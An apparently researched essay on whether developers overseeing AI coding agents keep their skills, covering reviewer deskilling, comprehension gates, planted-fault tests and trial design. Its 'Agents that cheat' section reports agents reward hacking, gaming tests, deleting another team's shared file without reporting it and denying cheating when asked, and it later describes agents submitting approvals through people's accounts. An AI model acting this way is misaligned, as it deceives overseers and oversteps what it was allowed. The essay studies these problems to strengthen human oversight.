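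Laboratory research explains why this might help. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in simulated X-ray images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Artificial threats make targets more common and provide feedback that screeners otherwise almost never get.

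It is harder to show that the practice catches more real bombs, because there are too few of them for an airport to measure how often it misses one. Detecting artificial threats is a stand-in for detecting real ones, and screeners who see the same library of pictures for long enough may learn to recognise those particular pictures. The method is probably better at showing who is paying attention than at teaching anyone to recognise a new kind of threat. It also delays passengers slightly each time a screener stops to respond.

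Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI agent's output in a similar way, and giving reviewers who miss too many a break, a different task or more training. They warn that employers could misuse the results to judge reviewers' performance, and that reviewers may try to score well on the test instead of overseeing the agent well.

Bainbridge also objected that making a computer fail more often, just to keep people alert, would teach them not to trust it. This is less of a problem at an airport because the fake bomb is not a mistake by the X-ray machine. A planted bug in an agent's code would look exactly like the agent's own mistake, so developers who never learned which bugs were planted would think the agent less reliable than it is. Telling them right after each review, as the airport software does, should largely solve this. A little extra distrust may help if developers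 currently trust the agent too much.

### Programmers over six months

The studies of pilots and doctors follow people over months or years of automated work, or at least test them afterwards. Research on programmers has begun to cover similar periods. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Ninety-five people who used AI coding tools completed both surveys.

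By the second questionnaire, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and only 2% said they spent more. Over the six months, the matched group's work shifted modestly from designing and writing towards testing, debugging and reviewing. Vella and Blincoe propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI tool, judging its output and correcting it.

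They argue that this differs from watching an autopilot. Engineers decide from one prompt to the next what to hand over, and must judge each piece of code without a target reading to compare it with. Supervising a coding assistant is therefore more active than monitoring a plant, which may protect people from some of the out-of-the-loop problem. But most of these engineers were using tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT in 2024 and early 2025. Agents that work alone for long periods make programming more like supervising an autopilot, especially if developers rarely watch them run.

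The study also found that 84% of respondents at both times said AI had made them more productive. But over the same period, the share of the matched group who said it had worsened their concentration, mental effort or feedback on their work rose from 14% to 27%. The study excluded engineers who had given up on AI tools, so the results for all engineers may be less positive.

Engineers who spend less time writing code get less practice, as do pilots who spend more hours on autopilot, but the questionnaires can't measure how the lost practice affected their skills. Vella and Blincoe also asked how people thought AI had affected their skills and confidence, but their paper does not report the answers. The open comments were mixed. One engineer felt AI had given them a "level up on understanding new concepts", while another said it destroyed the process of learning something new.

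Research on AI safety has paid little attention to this question. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at several leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none about deskilling, meaning the loss of skill through reliance on AI. A keyword search can miss relevant papers, and most research on programmers appears elsewhere, so the result mainly shows what the people who build AI systems have been studying.

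The experiments with programmers tested them without AI after a few weeks at most. In the 1971 flying study, participants' mental skills had clearly declined after four months without practice. If programming skills fade at a similar rate, Vella and Blincoe could have detected the loss over the six months between their questionnaires by adding a short debugging task without AI to each one.

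## Do overseers still need to understand the code?

Overseers still need to understand much about the software that agents write, but not necessarily every line. For many everyday changes, knowing how the system should behave and what its checks prove probably matters more. If so, a guardrail that only trains people to explain code may teach the wrong skill. Some developers go further and argue that nobody needs to read code at all, and their position has become harder to dismiss as agents have improved.

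### Expertise in the task, not in coding

The largest dataset on the value of understanding comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated the person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. The rating reflected how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them.

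This does not measure coding skill. A senior engineer asking their first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice when it gets an unusual case wrong.

A session counted as a verified success if the person seemed to have achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the person's own confirmation. Novices met this standard in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Of the novices' sessions that ran into trouble, 19% ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else's.

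A background in software made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%.

These results are correlational. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on type of work, subject, approximate value, month and the person's broad occupational group, but experts may differ from novices in other ways. A more serious problem is that the expertise rating and the outcome both came from the same transcript. Someone who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and the passing tests then count as evidence of success. A session that goes badly may also make a competent person look like a novice. The method probably accounts for some of the gap between experts and novices, though it is hard to say how much.

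If the gap is at least partly real, it supports training people more in the problem they are solving than in code. It also suggests that they don't need to become experts, because most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. For the enrolment button, a useful overseer would know that a student must not see a course as booked until the university has recorded the booking.

But Anthropic could not observe what happened to the code afterwards. A session that produced the enrolment function without `await` could easily count as a verified success, because the tests might pass and the developer might be pleased. The analysis is therefore better evidence of who can get an agent to finish a task than of who catches its mistakes.

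### Agents that cheat

Mistakes are harder to catch when the agent has found a way to pass a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents do this in 25 scenarios. In results from late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The amount of cheating an overseer has to catch therefore depends heavily on the agent.

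The tests count several kinds of cheating, including tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. Anyone who knew who used the file could object to that without reading any code. But if an agent made the enrolment test pass by having the program behave differently during tests, someone would have to read the code or try the button under other conditions to catch it.

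A passing test can mean even less if the agent knows that passing is all that counts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that the team would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, since 34% of agents still cheated.

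Asking the agent may not help either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked.

These rates all come from tests, which probably offer more openings for cheating than everyday work does. Even in tests, the best agents now rarely cheat. That leaves people fewer faults to find, but it may also make them less ready to catch the next one, as with the out-of-the-loop problem in aviation.

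Mitchell and colleagues think the problem could reinforce itself. They argue that overseeing an agent wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires, so people increasingly approve work because its explanation is fluent. If developers then use those approvals to evaluate or train the next agent, it may become better at producing fluent explanations than at doing sound work. It might even learn which failures people are unlikely to inspect.

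The loop is plausible, but nobody has shown it operating from end to end. It also depends on how companies train their agents. Mitchell and colleagues mention that developers increasingly use feedback from AI models in place of people's ratings, and take this as a reason not to count on human feedback as a safeguard. This shift is also a reason to worry less about the loop, because a careless approval can do little harm to training that doesn't use it.

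They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Their answer is that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. The second is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem, to which they reply that explanations can mislead a tired reader. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete, which they say assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

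The low cheating rates of the newest models make the last reply somewhat weaker, though a rate of 0.8% would still mean eight bad results per thousand tasks. The other two replies are reasonable, but none of the three shows that overseers have to understand code in particular. Mitchell and colleagues ask for expertise in the task, which someone can have without being able to read JavaScript.

### The case for not reading the code

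Some teams have already stopped reading the code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, reports that the software company StrongDM forbids people to write or review code. They write specifications and scenarios instead, and agents write and test the program until it satisfies them. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team at OpenAI that built a product in five months without writing any code by hand. Lopopolo thinks this was roughly a tenth of the time it would otherwise have taken. A commentary on that project, also titled *Harness Engineering*, gives the product's size as over a million lines.

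Nobody can closely read a million lines of code in five months and do anything else. Requiring people to understand every line therefore rules out producing code at this speed. That may be the right choice for some software, but a team should recognise that it is making that choice.

Relying on code without reading it also has a precedent. Programmers once wrote much of their software as machine instructions. In 1957 the FORTRAN compiler began translating a more readable language into those instructions, and programmers gradually stopped checking the result. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) traces what replaced the checking. Researchers proved that particular translations were correct, wrote standard tests that every compiler had to pass, and later generated random programs to see whether different compilers disagreed. By 2009 a realistic compiler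 had a formal proof of correctness.

Few people would now call a programmer careless for not reading machine code. One view is that the code agents write should be treated the same way, and that insisting people understand it is nostalgia.

Ferris and Bonilla accept only part of the analogy. A compiler receives a program that specifies what the computer should do, while an agent has to guess what a vague request means. Agents also act on live systems and may change their own tests. The request "let students enrol with one click" does not specify what should happen when a save fails, so nobody can check the missing `await` against it. When people stopped reading machine code, they still had source code, which they understood. Anyone who stops reading source code needs something equally precise in its place.

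Formal proof could reduce the need for overseers to read code sooner than many people expect. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. If agents can do that, they can probably prove that many ordinary programs meet their specifications. Overseers would then have no reason to check that code against its specification themselves. But someone would still have to notice that the specification for the enrolment button had left out failed saves.

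Someone also has to be accountable for what the software does. StrongDM builds security software, and Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that removing human review inverts the way we assign that responsibility. This objection is more legal than practical, because a reviewer who understood nothing could formally satisfy it by signing off, without making anyone safer.

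### Twice the changes and no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when review can't keep up. The study covers 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company more or less reached it after ten months, when AI was writing about 90% of pull requests.

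| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Lines changed in the typical pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment. If comments are a fair sign of careful reading, the typical reviewer read about as much code carefully as before, and most of the additional code was approved without a careful reading. Reviewers may therefore have been getting as much practice as before while overseeing a much smaller part of the system.

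Yet nothing obviously broke, and the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This supports reading less, because reverts should probably have increased if human reviewers had been catching many serious faults that AI reviewers and tests missed.

But a revert rate can miss many faults. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. Suppose the enrolment function goes live without `await`. A few students on slow connections lose a course and assume they forgot to click. Weeks later, someone recognises the pattern and asks an agent to fix the bug. The repair counts as a bug fix, so the revert rate doesn't change.

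Bug fixes grew faster than other work. He and colleagues estimate that each developer produced 2.6 times as many of them, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They can't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They did check whether developers followed an AI-authored change with a fix more often than with a new feature in the next two weeks, and found no difference. That is somewhat reassuring, but the check misses fixes made by other developers and faults that take longer to surface.

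A falling revert rate can also mislead. Reverts per developer rose by about 40%, but other pull requests rose by more, so reverts made up a smaller share of the total even though people had more failed changes to deal with.

Some damage never leads to a revert because the program still works. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), an account by a developer with more than 20 years' experience, sorts an agent's mistakes by how long they take to be noticed. Code that doesn't run is the least worrying, since everyone sees it at once. Duplicated components and needlessly complicated designs are the worst, because they may not cause trouble until weeks or months later. The developer's experience helped most with these. The account describes agents from early 2025, and current ones are much better, so its examples may be more outdated than its point about delay.

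He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and say they can't rule out slower harms. The company also didn't test how well its developers understood the code. Its revert rate could stay low for years while their understanding declined, as long as agents kept repairing whatever broke.

### A healthcare platform run without reading the code

In their own case study, Ferris and Bonilla examined how a woman with no training in software engineering oversaw coding agents when she could not read the code. She used the agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handled scheduling, payroll, note-taking support, backups and access control. The researchers interviewed her twice in the summer of 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

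She described each feature and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. One agent wrote the code, the project's tests ran, and a separate agent reviewed the change without seeing the earlier conversation. She then tried the feature in a private copy of the platform. Nothing went live without her approval, and the agents had no access to production data. When something failed, she had an agent look for similar problems elsewhere, and approved lessons went into records that agents used in later sessions.

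Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four outside references, including two lists of common web security risks and the security rule under US health-privacy law. Her checks covered 69 of the 84 items, which is impressive for somebody who had not consulted the references. But this shows only that she had a check for each of those 69 concerns, and several of the checks did not work.

| What went wrong | The question it raises about any check |
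|---|---|
| Backup monitors confirmed intermediate steps, but not that a usable backup existed | Does the check look at the outcome, or at something that usually accompanies it? |
| An audit stopped running, and nobody received a warning | Is there evidence that the check ran? |
| A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result | Do missing results stay visible? |
| A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations | How much can the check do if it is wrong? |

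The faulty pass rate is especially easy to overlook. If 20 of 100 checks stop running and the other 80 pass, a report with this fault shows a pass rate of 100%.

She could judge a page by using it, but she couldn't see whether a backup would work, so she depended on evidence produced by software. She came to distrust such evidence until she had tested it. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. To check a test, she deliberately recreated the failure it was meant to detect and confirmed that the test then failed. Programmers use the same idea in mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to a program to see whether its tests detect them.

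This would have worked well on the enrolment function, although just trying the button on a fast connection would not have been enough. If she had made the database refuse a save and the test had still passed, she would have known that the test was useless for this purpose, even without knowing what `await` means.

An experienced engineer might have avoided some of the failures. Anyone who has lost data knows that the only convincing test of a backup is to restore it, and reading the monitor's code might have revealed that it checked the wrong thing. But professional teams make these mistakes too, and the case includes no professional team to compare her with.

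### Did the workflow teach her?

This may be a case of training, in which someone began by trusting passing checks and learned through failures to ask what a pass meant, but one retrospective case can't prove it.

Nobody tested her judgment at the start, so any improvement can't be measured. She may always have been suspicious, which would have made her more likely to succeed at such an unusual project and to end up in a case study. She also gave her account in interviews after she knew how the incidents had turned out. The project records help confirm what failed and when, but are less useful for showing what she understood at the time.

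The agents could also account for much of the improvement. The outside standards are public, and the models may well have been trained on them, so some of the 69 checks may reflect that training. The lessons from each failure went into the project's records for later sessions, so the project could have improved even if she had forgotten every lesson. The four questions are a summary by Ferris and Bonilla, who do not show that she could apply them to a different system.

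They say the study does not establish that the workflow reduced defects or that the platform was secure. They also warn that the operator may have seen her own work too favourably, and that the reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots.

The case does show that someone can exercise real control over software she couldn't have written. She decided what went live, kept the agents away from sensitive data and discovered that some of her own safeguards were broken. A comprehension gate that required her to explain the code would have excluded her from the project, and it isn't obvious that her patients or staff would have been better off.

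### Which understanding should a guardrail train?

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "understanding" to mean different things. An overseer can understand the code, the system's behaviour or what a check proves, and each kind of understanding calls for different guardrails.

| What the person understands | Example from the enrolment button | What might train it |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Sees that `await` is missing and puts it back | Explaining or repairing the function |
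| The system's behaviour | Knows that the list must match the database even when a save fails | Predicting, before approving a plan, what should happen when something goes wrong |
| What a check proves | Knows that a test on a fast connection is no evidence about failed saves | Breaking the program on purpose to see whether the test fails |

People who know the code have the advantage when a program fails in a way nobody foresaw. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* describes an agent that responded to a memory error by allocating more memory, without investigating why the program needed so much. A person needs some knowledge of how programs work to recognise that as a poor repair. Oertel and colleagues compared self-written code with unseen code and found that familiarity also helps people spot faults.

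But an agent may rewrite a function next month, and what the developer learned by explaining the old version is then mostly useless, unless they also learned something general about waiting for a database. Knowing that enrolments must survive a failed save remains useful however often the code changes. So does the habit of asking whether a check has run, which also helps on other projects. If a team can do only a little training, these are probably better things to teach most of its people.

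These kinds of knowledge can't replace each other, though. Someone with an excellent grasp of what tests prove may still not know that students sometimes enrol from a train with a poor connection. And someone who knows both may still be unable to repair the program when the agent can't. StrongDM's approach assumes that this will happen too rarely to matter, or that another agent will make the repair. That is a reasonable risk for an internal tool, but it would be reckless at present for a hospital's medication records, because a fault could injure someone before anyone noticed it.

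A team could therefore require code-level understanding only where a failure would be serious or the checks are weak, and require the other two kinds everywhere. This fits the argument in *Harness Engineering* that the rules and tools around an agent should direct people's input to where it matters most. It also fits Storey's view that a team needs to understand its system collectively, which allows for only a few members knowing the code well. But somebody has to decide which parts are critical, and a team that has lost track of its system may decide badly.

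Most of the programming experiments on guardrails, including the one with VibeCheck, measured how well people wrote, explained or repaired code. Hardly anyone has tested whether a guardrail can teach people to spot a missing requirement or a check that proves nothing, so the case for training those abilities depends mainly on reasoning and on examples such as the healthcare platform.

It is also unclear whether people can learn to judge checks well without first learning to program. The healthcare operator seems to have done so to some extent. But many engineers who are good at doubting tests learned to by writing code that passed its tests and still failed. If that experience is necessary, junior developers will still need to learn to write and repair code, even if they later spend little time reading it.

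## How could a team tell whether its guardrails train people, and at what cost?

To tell whether a guardrail trains people, a team has to test them without AI, preferably some weeks later, and compare them with similar people who worked without the guardrail. The guardrail's own records mostly show that people went through the step. If a comprehension gate takes as long as it did in Sankaranarayanan's experiment, using one on every change adds about a third to building time, and using one on one change in five adds about 7%. Both percentages are probably too low for agents that write code faster.

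### Records that are easy to collect

The pass rate is the easiest figure to get from a comprehension gate and probably the least useful. People had to pass Sankaranarayanan's gate to merge their code, yet ten of the 26 then failed the repair. The first-attempt pass rate is only slightly more useful, because it rises both when people understand more code and when they learn what kind of answer passes.

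An approval may not show that a person made a decision. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech startup that required an approval from an account other than the code author's. Agents ran scripts that checked that the tests had passed, then submitted the approval through a person's account. The platform recorded the account and the time, but not who had decided.

Approval rates can also hide how much people correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after fixing it. The approval rate is 100%, although the agent keeps making mistakes.

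Review rates are even harder to interpret when they combine different kinds of change. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examines two collections of agent-written pull requests. In one, people reviewed 53% of changes that also touched deployment settings and 47.5% of other changes. In the other, they reviewed 36% and 52.5%, respectively. A team that looked only at its overall review rate could miss a sharp fall in review of its riskiest changes.

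Longer reviews are not necessarily better. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants spent about four minutes searching code they had never seen and two minutes searching their own, but found a smaller share of the faults in the unseen code. They took longer because the code was unfamiliar, so a long review may mean that the reviewer is struggling to understand the code rather than checking it carefully.

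Confidence is not a reliable sign either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that check a result, such as whether a list is in order. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as well as guessing. They were equally confident about both, at roughly 4 out of 5. They were more confident when an assertion came with an inaccurate or incomplete comment than when it had no comment.

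Self-ratings still have some value. In the fault-finding experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of self-rated understanding was associated with about 20% less time per fault. Balepur and colleagues found that students' ratings correlated with their measured understanding. A team could use ratings to find code that its developers feel unsure about. But ratings are weak evidence that a gate works, because explaining something may make people more confident without making them more competent.

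### Better tests

The most direct test is to have someone repair a fault without AI. A team can take a fault it has already fixed, put it back into a private copy of the program, and give someone half an hour to find and repair it. The person shouldn't be the one who fixed it originally, since they may remember the answer. It helps to record the time as well as success, because a gate may speed up people who would have succeeded anyway.

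A team can test whether people notice problems without being told about them by planting faults in the code they review. The changes that Oertel and colleagues used, such as swapping a plus for a minus, are easy to make in almost any program. A team should also plant omissions, such as a missing response to a failed save, because agents can leave out whole requirements. The team should reveal each planted fault straight after the review, as is done with false threats in airport X-rays, and make sure that none reaches customers.

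One reviewer's results will be too noisy to interpret for a long time. Someone who sees one planted fault a week for 12 weeks and catches eight has a detection rate of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 86%. Pooling ten such reviewers would give 120 results and narrow the interval to roughly eight percentage points either side, or somewhat more because results from the same person tend to be alike. This is a reason to judge the guardrail rather than individual reviewers. The team should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every fault.

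A team can test retention by asking people to explain a change some weeks later. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues offer a good model for marking the answers. Three people scored each answer from 0 to 2 without knowing which group the student belonged to. The questions covered both general concepts and details of the student's program. A workplace version should let people see the code, because an overseer would have it, but with the comments removed, because they may already contain the explanation.

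Some people will struggle to explain even code they wrote themselves. *Explain Your Code* cites research from 2021 in which about a third of introductory students whose programs passed the tests had this problem. A team that expects everyone to explain their code well may therefore blame its AI tools for a problem that predates them.

These tests can show that a skill carries over only if some of the code is unfamiliar. The team could ask someone who has worked on the enrolment button to debug a payment form that displays "paid" before the bank confirms the payment. A second program with an unrelated fault would show whether the person has become better at debugging generally or only at noticing a missing `await`.

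Little research indicates how long to wait before testing. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a review of AI-personalised computing education in which most studies lasted a single semester, too short to show much about long-term retention or transfer. A first test after six weeks would be reasonable, with another after six months if people are still available.

### What a gate costs

In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, the gate raised average building time by 34%, from 48.2 to 64.6 minutes. If the added time is proportional to the share of changes that go through the gate, a team can estimate its own increase by multiplying 34% by that share.

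The table also shows what would happen if a faster agent built the same program in ten minutes and people still took as long to explain it as before. The ten-minute figure is an assumption.

| Share of changes gated | Extra time when building takes 48.2 minutes | Extra time when building takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34% | 164% |
| Half | 17% | 82% |
| One in five | 7% | 33% |

The 7% estimate assumes that gated changes are about as hard to explain as the rest, but a team that gates by risk will choose harder ones. If those take twice as long to explain, gating one in five changes adds about 14% to building time. Both figures also assume that professionals need as long as novices did, and that the gate doesn't change how people do the rest of their work. Building is only part of a developer's job, so the percentage increase in total working hours would be smaller.

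Agents make these assumptions less reliable because they make writing code much faster than explaining it, and they produce more changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer went from merging 21 pull requests a month to 44. If each explanation took ten minutes, gating every pull request would have taken 3.5 hours a month before the increase and 7.3 after. Gating one in five would take about an hour and a half at the higher volume. But the typical pull request had also become longer, so ten minutes may no longer be enough.

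A percentage of building time is therefore a poor basis for a time budget when the agent is fast. A team could instead decide how many hours a month each person should spend on explanations, then choose which changes are worth explaining. Two hours would allow 12 ten-minute explanations.

A team also has to weigh the time guardrails take against how often people will need to repair code without AI. In the experiment, 16.4 minutes per person raised the repair rate by 38.5 percentage points, or about 43 minutes for each additional person who could make the repair. If only one program in ten needs an unassisted repair, each additional successful repair requires about seven hours spent on guardrails. That is worthwhile for a system that schedules surgery, but not for a page that shows the lunch menu. Any skill that carried over to other programs would reduce the time required, but nobody has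 measured how much carries over.

### A trial that could answer the question

The existing experiment can't separate explanation from delay, or understanding from a useful hint. A better trial would randomly assign people to five groups.

| Group | What people do | What the group helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Use an agent with no gate | How people do without the guardrail |
| Matched delay | Use the same agent, but wait before accepting its changes | Whether slowing down is enough |
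| Gate | Explain each change before accepting it | Whether explaining adds anything to waiting |
| Gate with fading | Explain fewer changes as their results improve | Whether people keep the benefit at a lower cost |
| By hand | Work without AI | Whether the gate preserves what people normally learn |

Everyone should take an unassisted test before the trial, so the researchers can measure each person's gain. The waiting times for the matched-delay group could come from a pilot of the gate. That would let all five groups start together, unlike in the essay experiment.

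Someone who hasn't seen the gate's questions should choose the faults. For the course scheduler, one fault could be an error with back-to-back classes. Including a second fault that the questions do cover would help. If the gate helped people find only the second fault, they probably learned where to look from its questions.

The team should also tell every group the same thing about later tests, because expecting a test can improve memory. All groups should then repair both faults, plus one in an unfamiliar program, immediately and again about six weeks later. These sessions need supervision, because some people in earlier studies used AI after researchers told them not to.

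The number of people needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. For two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, a common approximation for the number in each group is

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Detecting an increase from 23% to 61.5%, as in the original experiment, takes about 22 people per group, and detecting half that increase, from 23% to about 42%, takes about 90 per group.

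It would be sensible to plan for the smaller effect, because small experiments often exaggerate, as the last Trio pilot seems to have done.

Some other comparisons need larger groups. If delay alone produced half of the gate's benefit, the trial would need about 100 people per group to distinguish the gate from the delay. Detecting the 7.7-point difference between the gate and working by hand would take about 600 per group. A trial could therefore show fairly easily that a gate beats unrestricted AI, but it would be hard to show that the gate is as good as writing the code by hand.

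Five groups of 90 make 450 people, which means recruiting about 560 if a fifth drop out before the last test. That is realistic for several universities or a very large employer, but not for a team of eight. Making professionals work by hand for months would also be hard, so the training period might have to be a short project for new staff.

A small team could randomise changes instead of people. Each developer would explain some changes at the gate and not others, then answer questions about both kinds a few weeks later. This would show whether the gate helps people understand particular code. It can't measure skill well, because a developer who learns at the gate to ask about failed saves will probably also ask about them on changes that don't go through it. That would be a good outcome, but it would shrink the difference between the two kinds of change and make the gate look less useful.

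### How enforcement fails in everyday use

People have months at work to find ways around a gate, but little time to do so in a two-hour study. Jarmak warns that a forcing step may improve the average result in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text. This warning is mostly design advice rather than a measured effect, but participants in Sankaranarayanan's experiment submitted empty explanations within a single session.

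Empty answers tend to look alike from one change to the next, but a team can spot the repetition only if it keeps the answers. To protect privacy, Sankaranarayanan's tool stored the length of each answer but not its text. Keeping a small sample for people to read would be a reasonable compromise. A more serious sign than repetition is that people pass on the first attempt more often but get no better at making repairs or finding planted faults.

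Jarmak also recommends questions that connect the decision to evidence. A reviewer can answer "Have you reviewed this?" with one click. For the enrolment button, a better question would be "What does the student see if the database refuses the save, and which test shows it?" The answer can still be wrong, but a colleague can check it.

Developers can also have another AI write the explanation. Long, fluent answers that arrive within seconds are a warning sign, and so is being unable to answer a simple follow-up question in person. The AI examiner in *Explain Your Code* makes it harder to use another AI by questioning students about specific lines of code in a room where they are recorded. This setup suits an occasional audit better than a check developers must pass every day.

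Someone can still rehearse for a live examination. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) argues that students who practise with an AI until they can handle unpredictable questions about their code have gained the understanding the course was meant to teach. This argument works if the questions are unpredictable, but it doesn't apply to a gate that uses the same question every time and accepts pasted text.

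Colleagues can do some of this questioning themselves. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written pull requests, about 60% said they ask for things such as a human rationale, disclosure of AI use or a clear owner before starting a review. One reviewer first asks newcomers to show that they understand the change. Such requests protect reviewers' time but may discourage contributors who would have learned from the review.

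Some people will avoid the gate. Sankaranarayanan's tool undid direct edits to a file and checked for other ways of saving AI-written code. It treated any insertion of at least two lines or 50 characters at once as AI-written, so a determined participant could probably have got around this by retyping the code in smaller pieces. At work, if the gate appears less often while the team merges as many changes as before, people may be bypassing it.

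A gate can also fail without anyone trying to avoid it. Jarmak built a queue in which agents' actions were supposed to wait for human approval, but an audit found that some scripts let actions through when a component was missing. A team can test for this by deliberately breaking the gate in a safe copy of the system and checking that a rejected change is still blocked.

Under deadlines, people may follow the rule but have no time to think. Tavantzis and colleagues quote a practitioner who says that deadline pressure "always favors speed". Jarmak cites a study in pathology in which time pressure made errors from trusting AI more severe, though not more frequent. In a software team, the signs of this would be faster answers and more exemptions just before a release.

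A strict gate could do harm during an emergency, so Jarmak recommends an exemption with a record of who used it, why, what it covered and what must happen afterwards. For training, the follow-up could be to explain the change a week later. Unlike a check meant to prevent damage, an explanation meant to teach can come after the merge. Waiting avoids holding up the repair and also tests retention.

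Experts may gain little from these guardrails. They pass the gate quickly, complain about it with good reason, and find about as many planted faults without it. Exempting people by seniority would be simple but risky. In Oertel and colleagues' analysis, each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time per fault, after accounting for self-rated programming ability and other factors. That odd result may not hold elsewhere, but it is a reason to base exemptions on repair tests instead of years of service.

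The other common reply is to base checks on risk or novelty. The adaptive coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues takes into account the size of a change, how much of the system it could affect and whether it involves security. It keeps some checks even for trusted developers, such as when it first reads a file. In a small test with an invented cautious developer, it caught all four changes that needed a check and interrupted unnecessarily twice. Claude Code with written instructions caught two of the four, with no unnecessary interruptions. This is early evidence that selective checks can work, but the test did not measure learning.

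The best place for a gate also depends on its purpose. Jarmak suggests interrupting people when they use AI to speed through work they believe they already understand, because that is when they check least. People exploring an unfamiliar problem are often already comparing alternatives, but a developer probably has more to learn from unfamiliar code. A team that wants to catch mistakes should therefore gate risky changes that people accept quickly, while one that wants to train people should start with code that is new to them.
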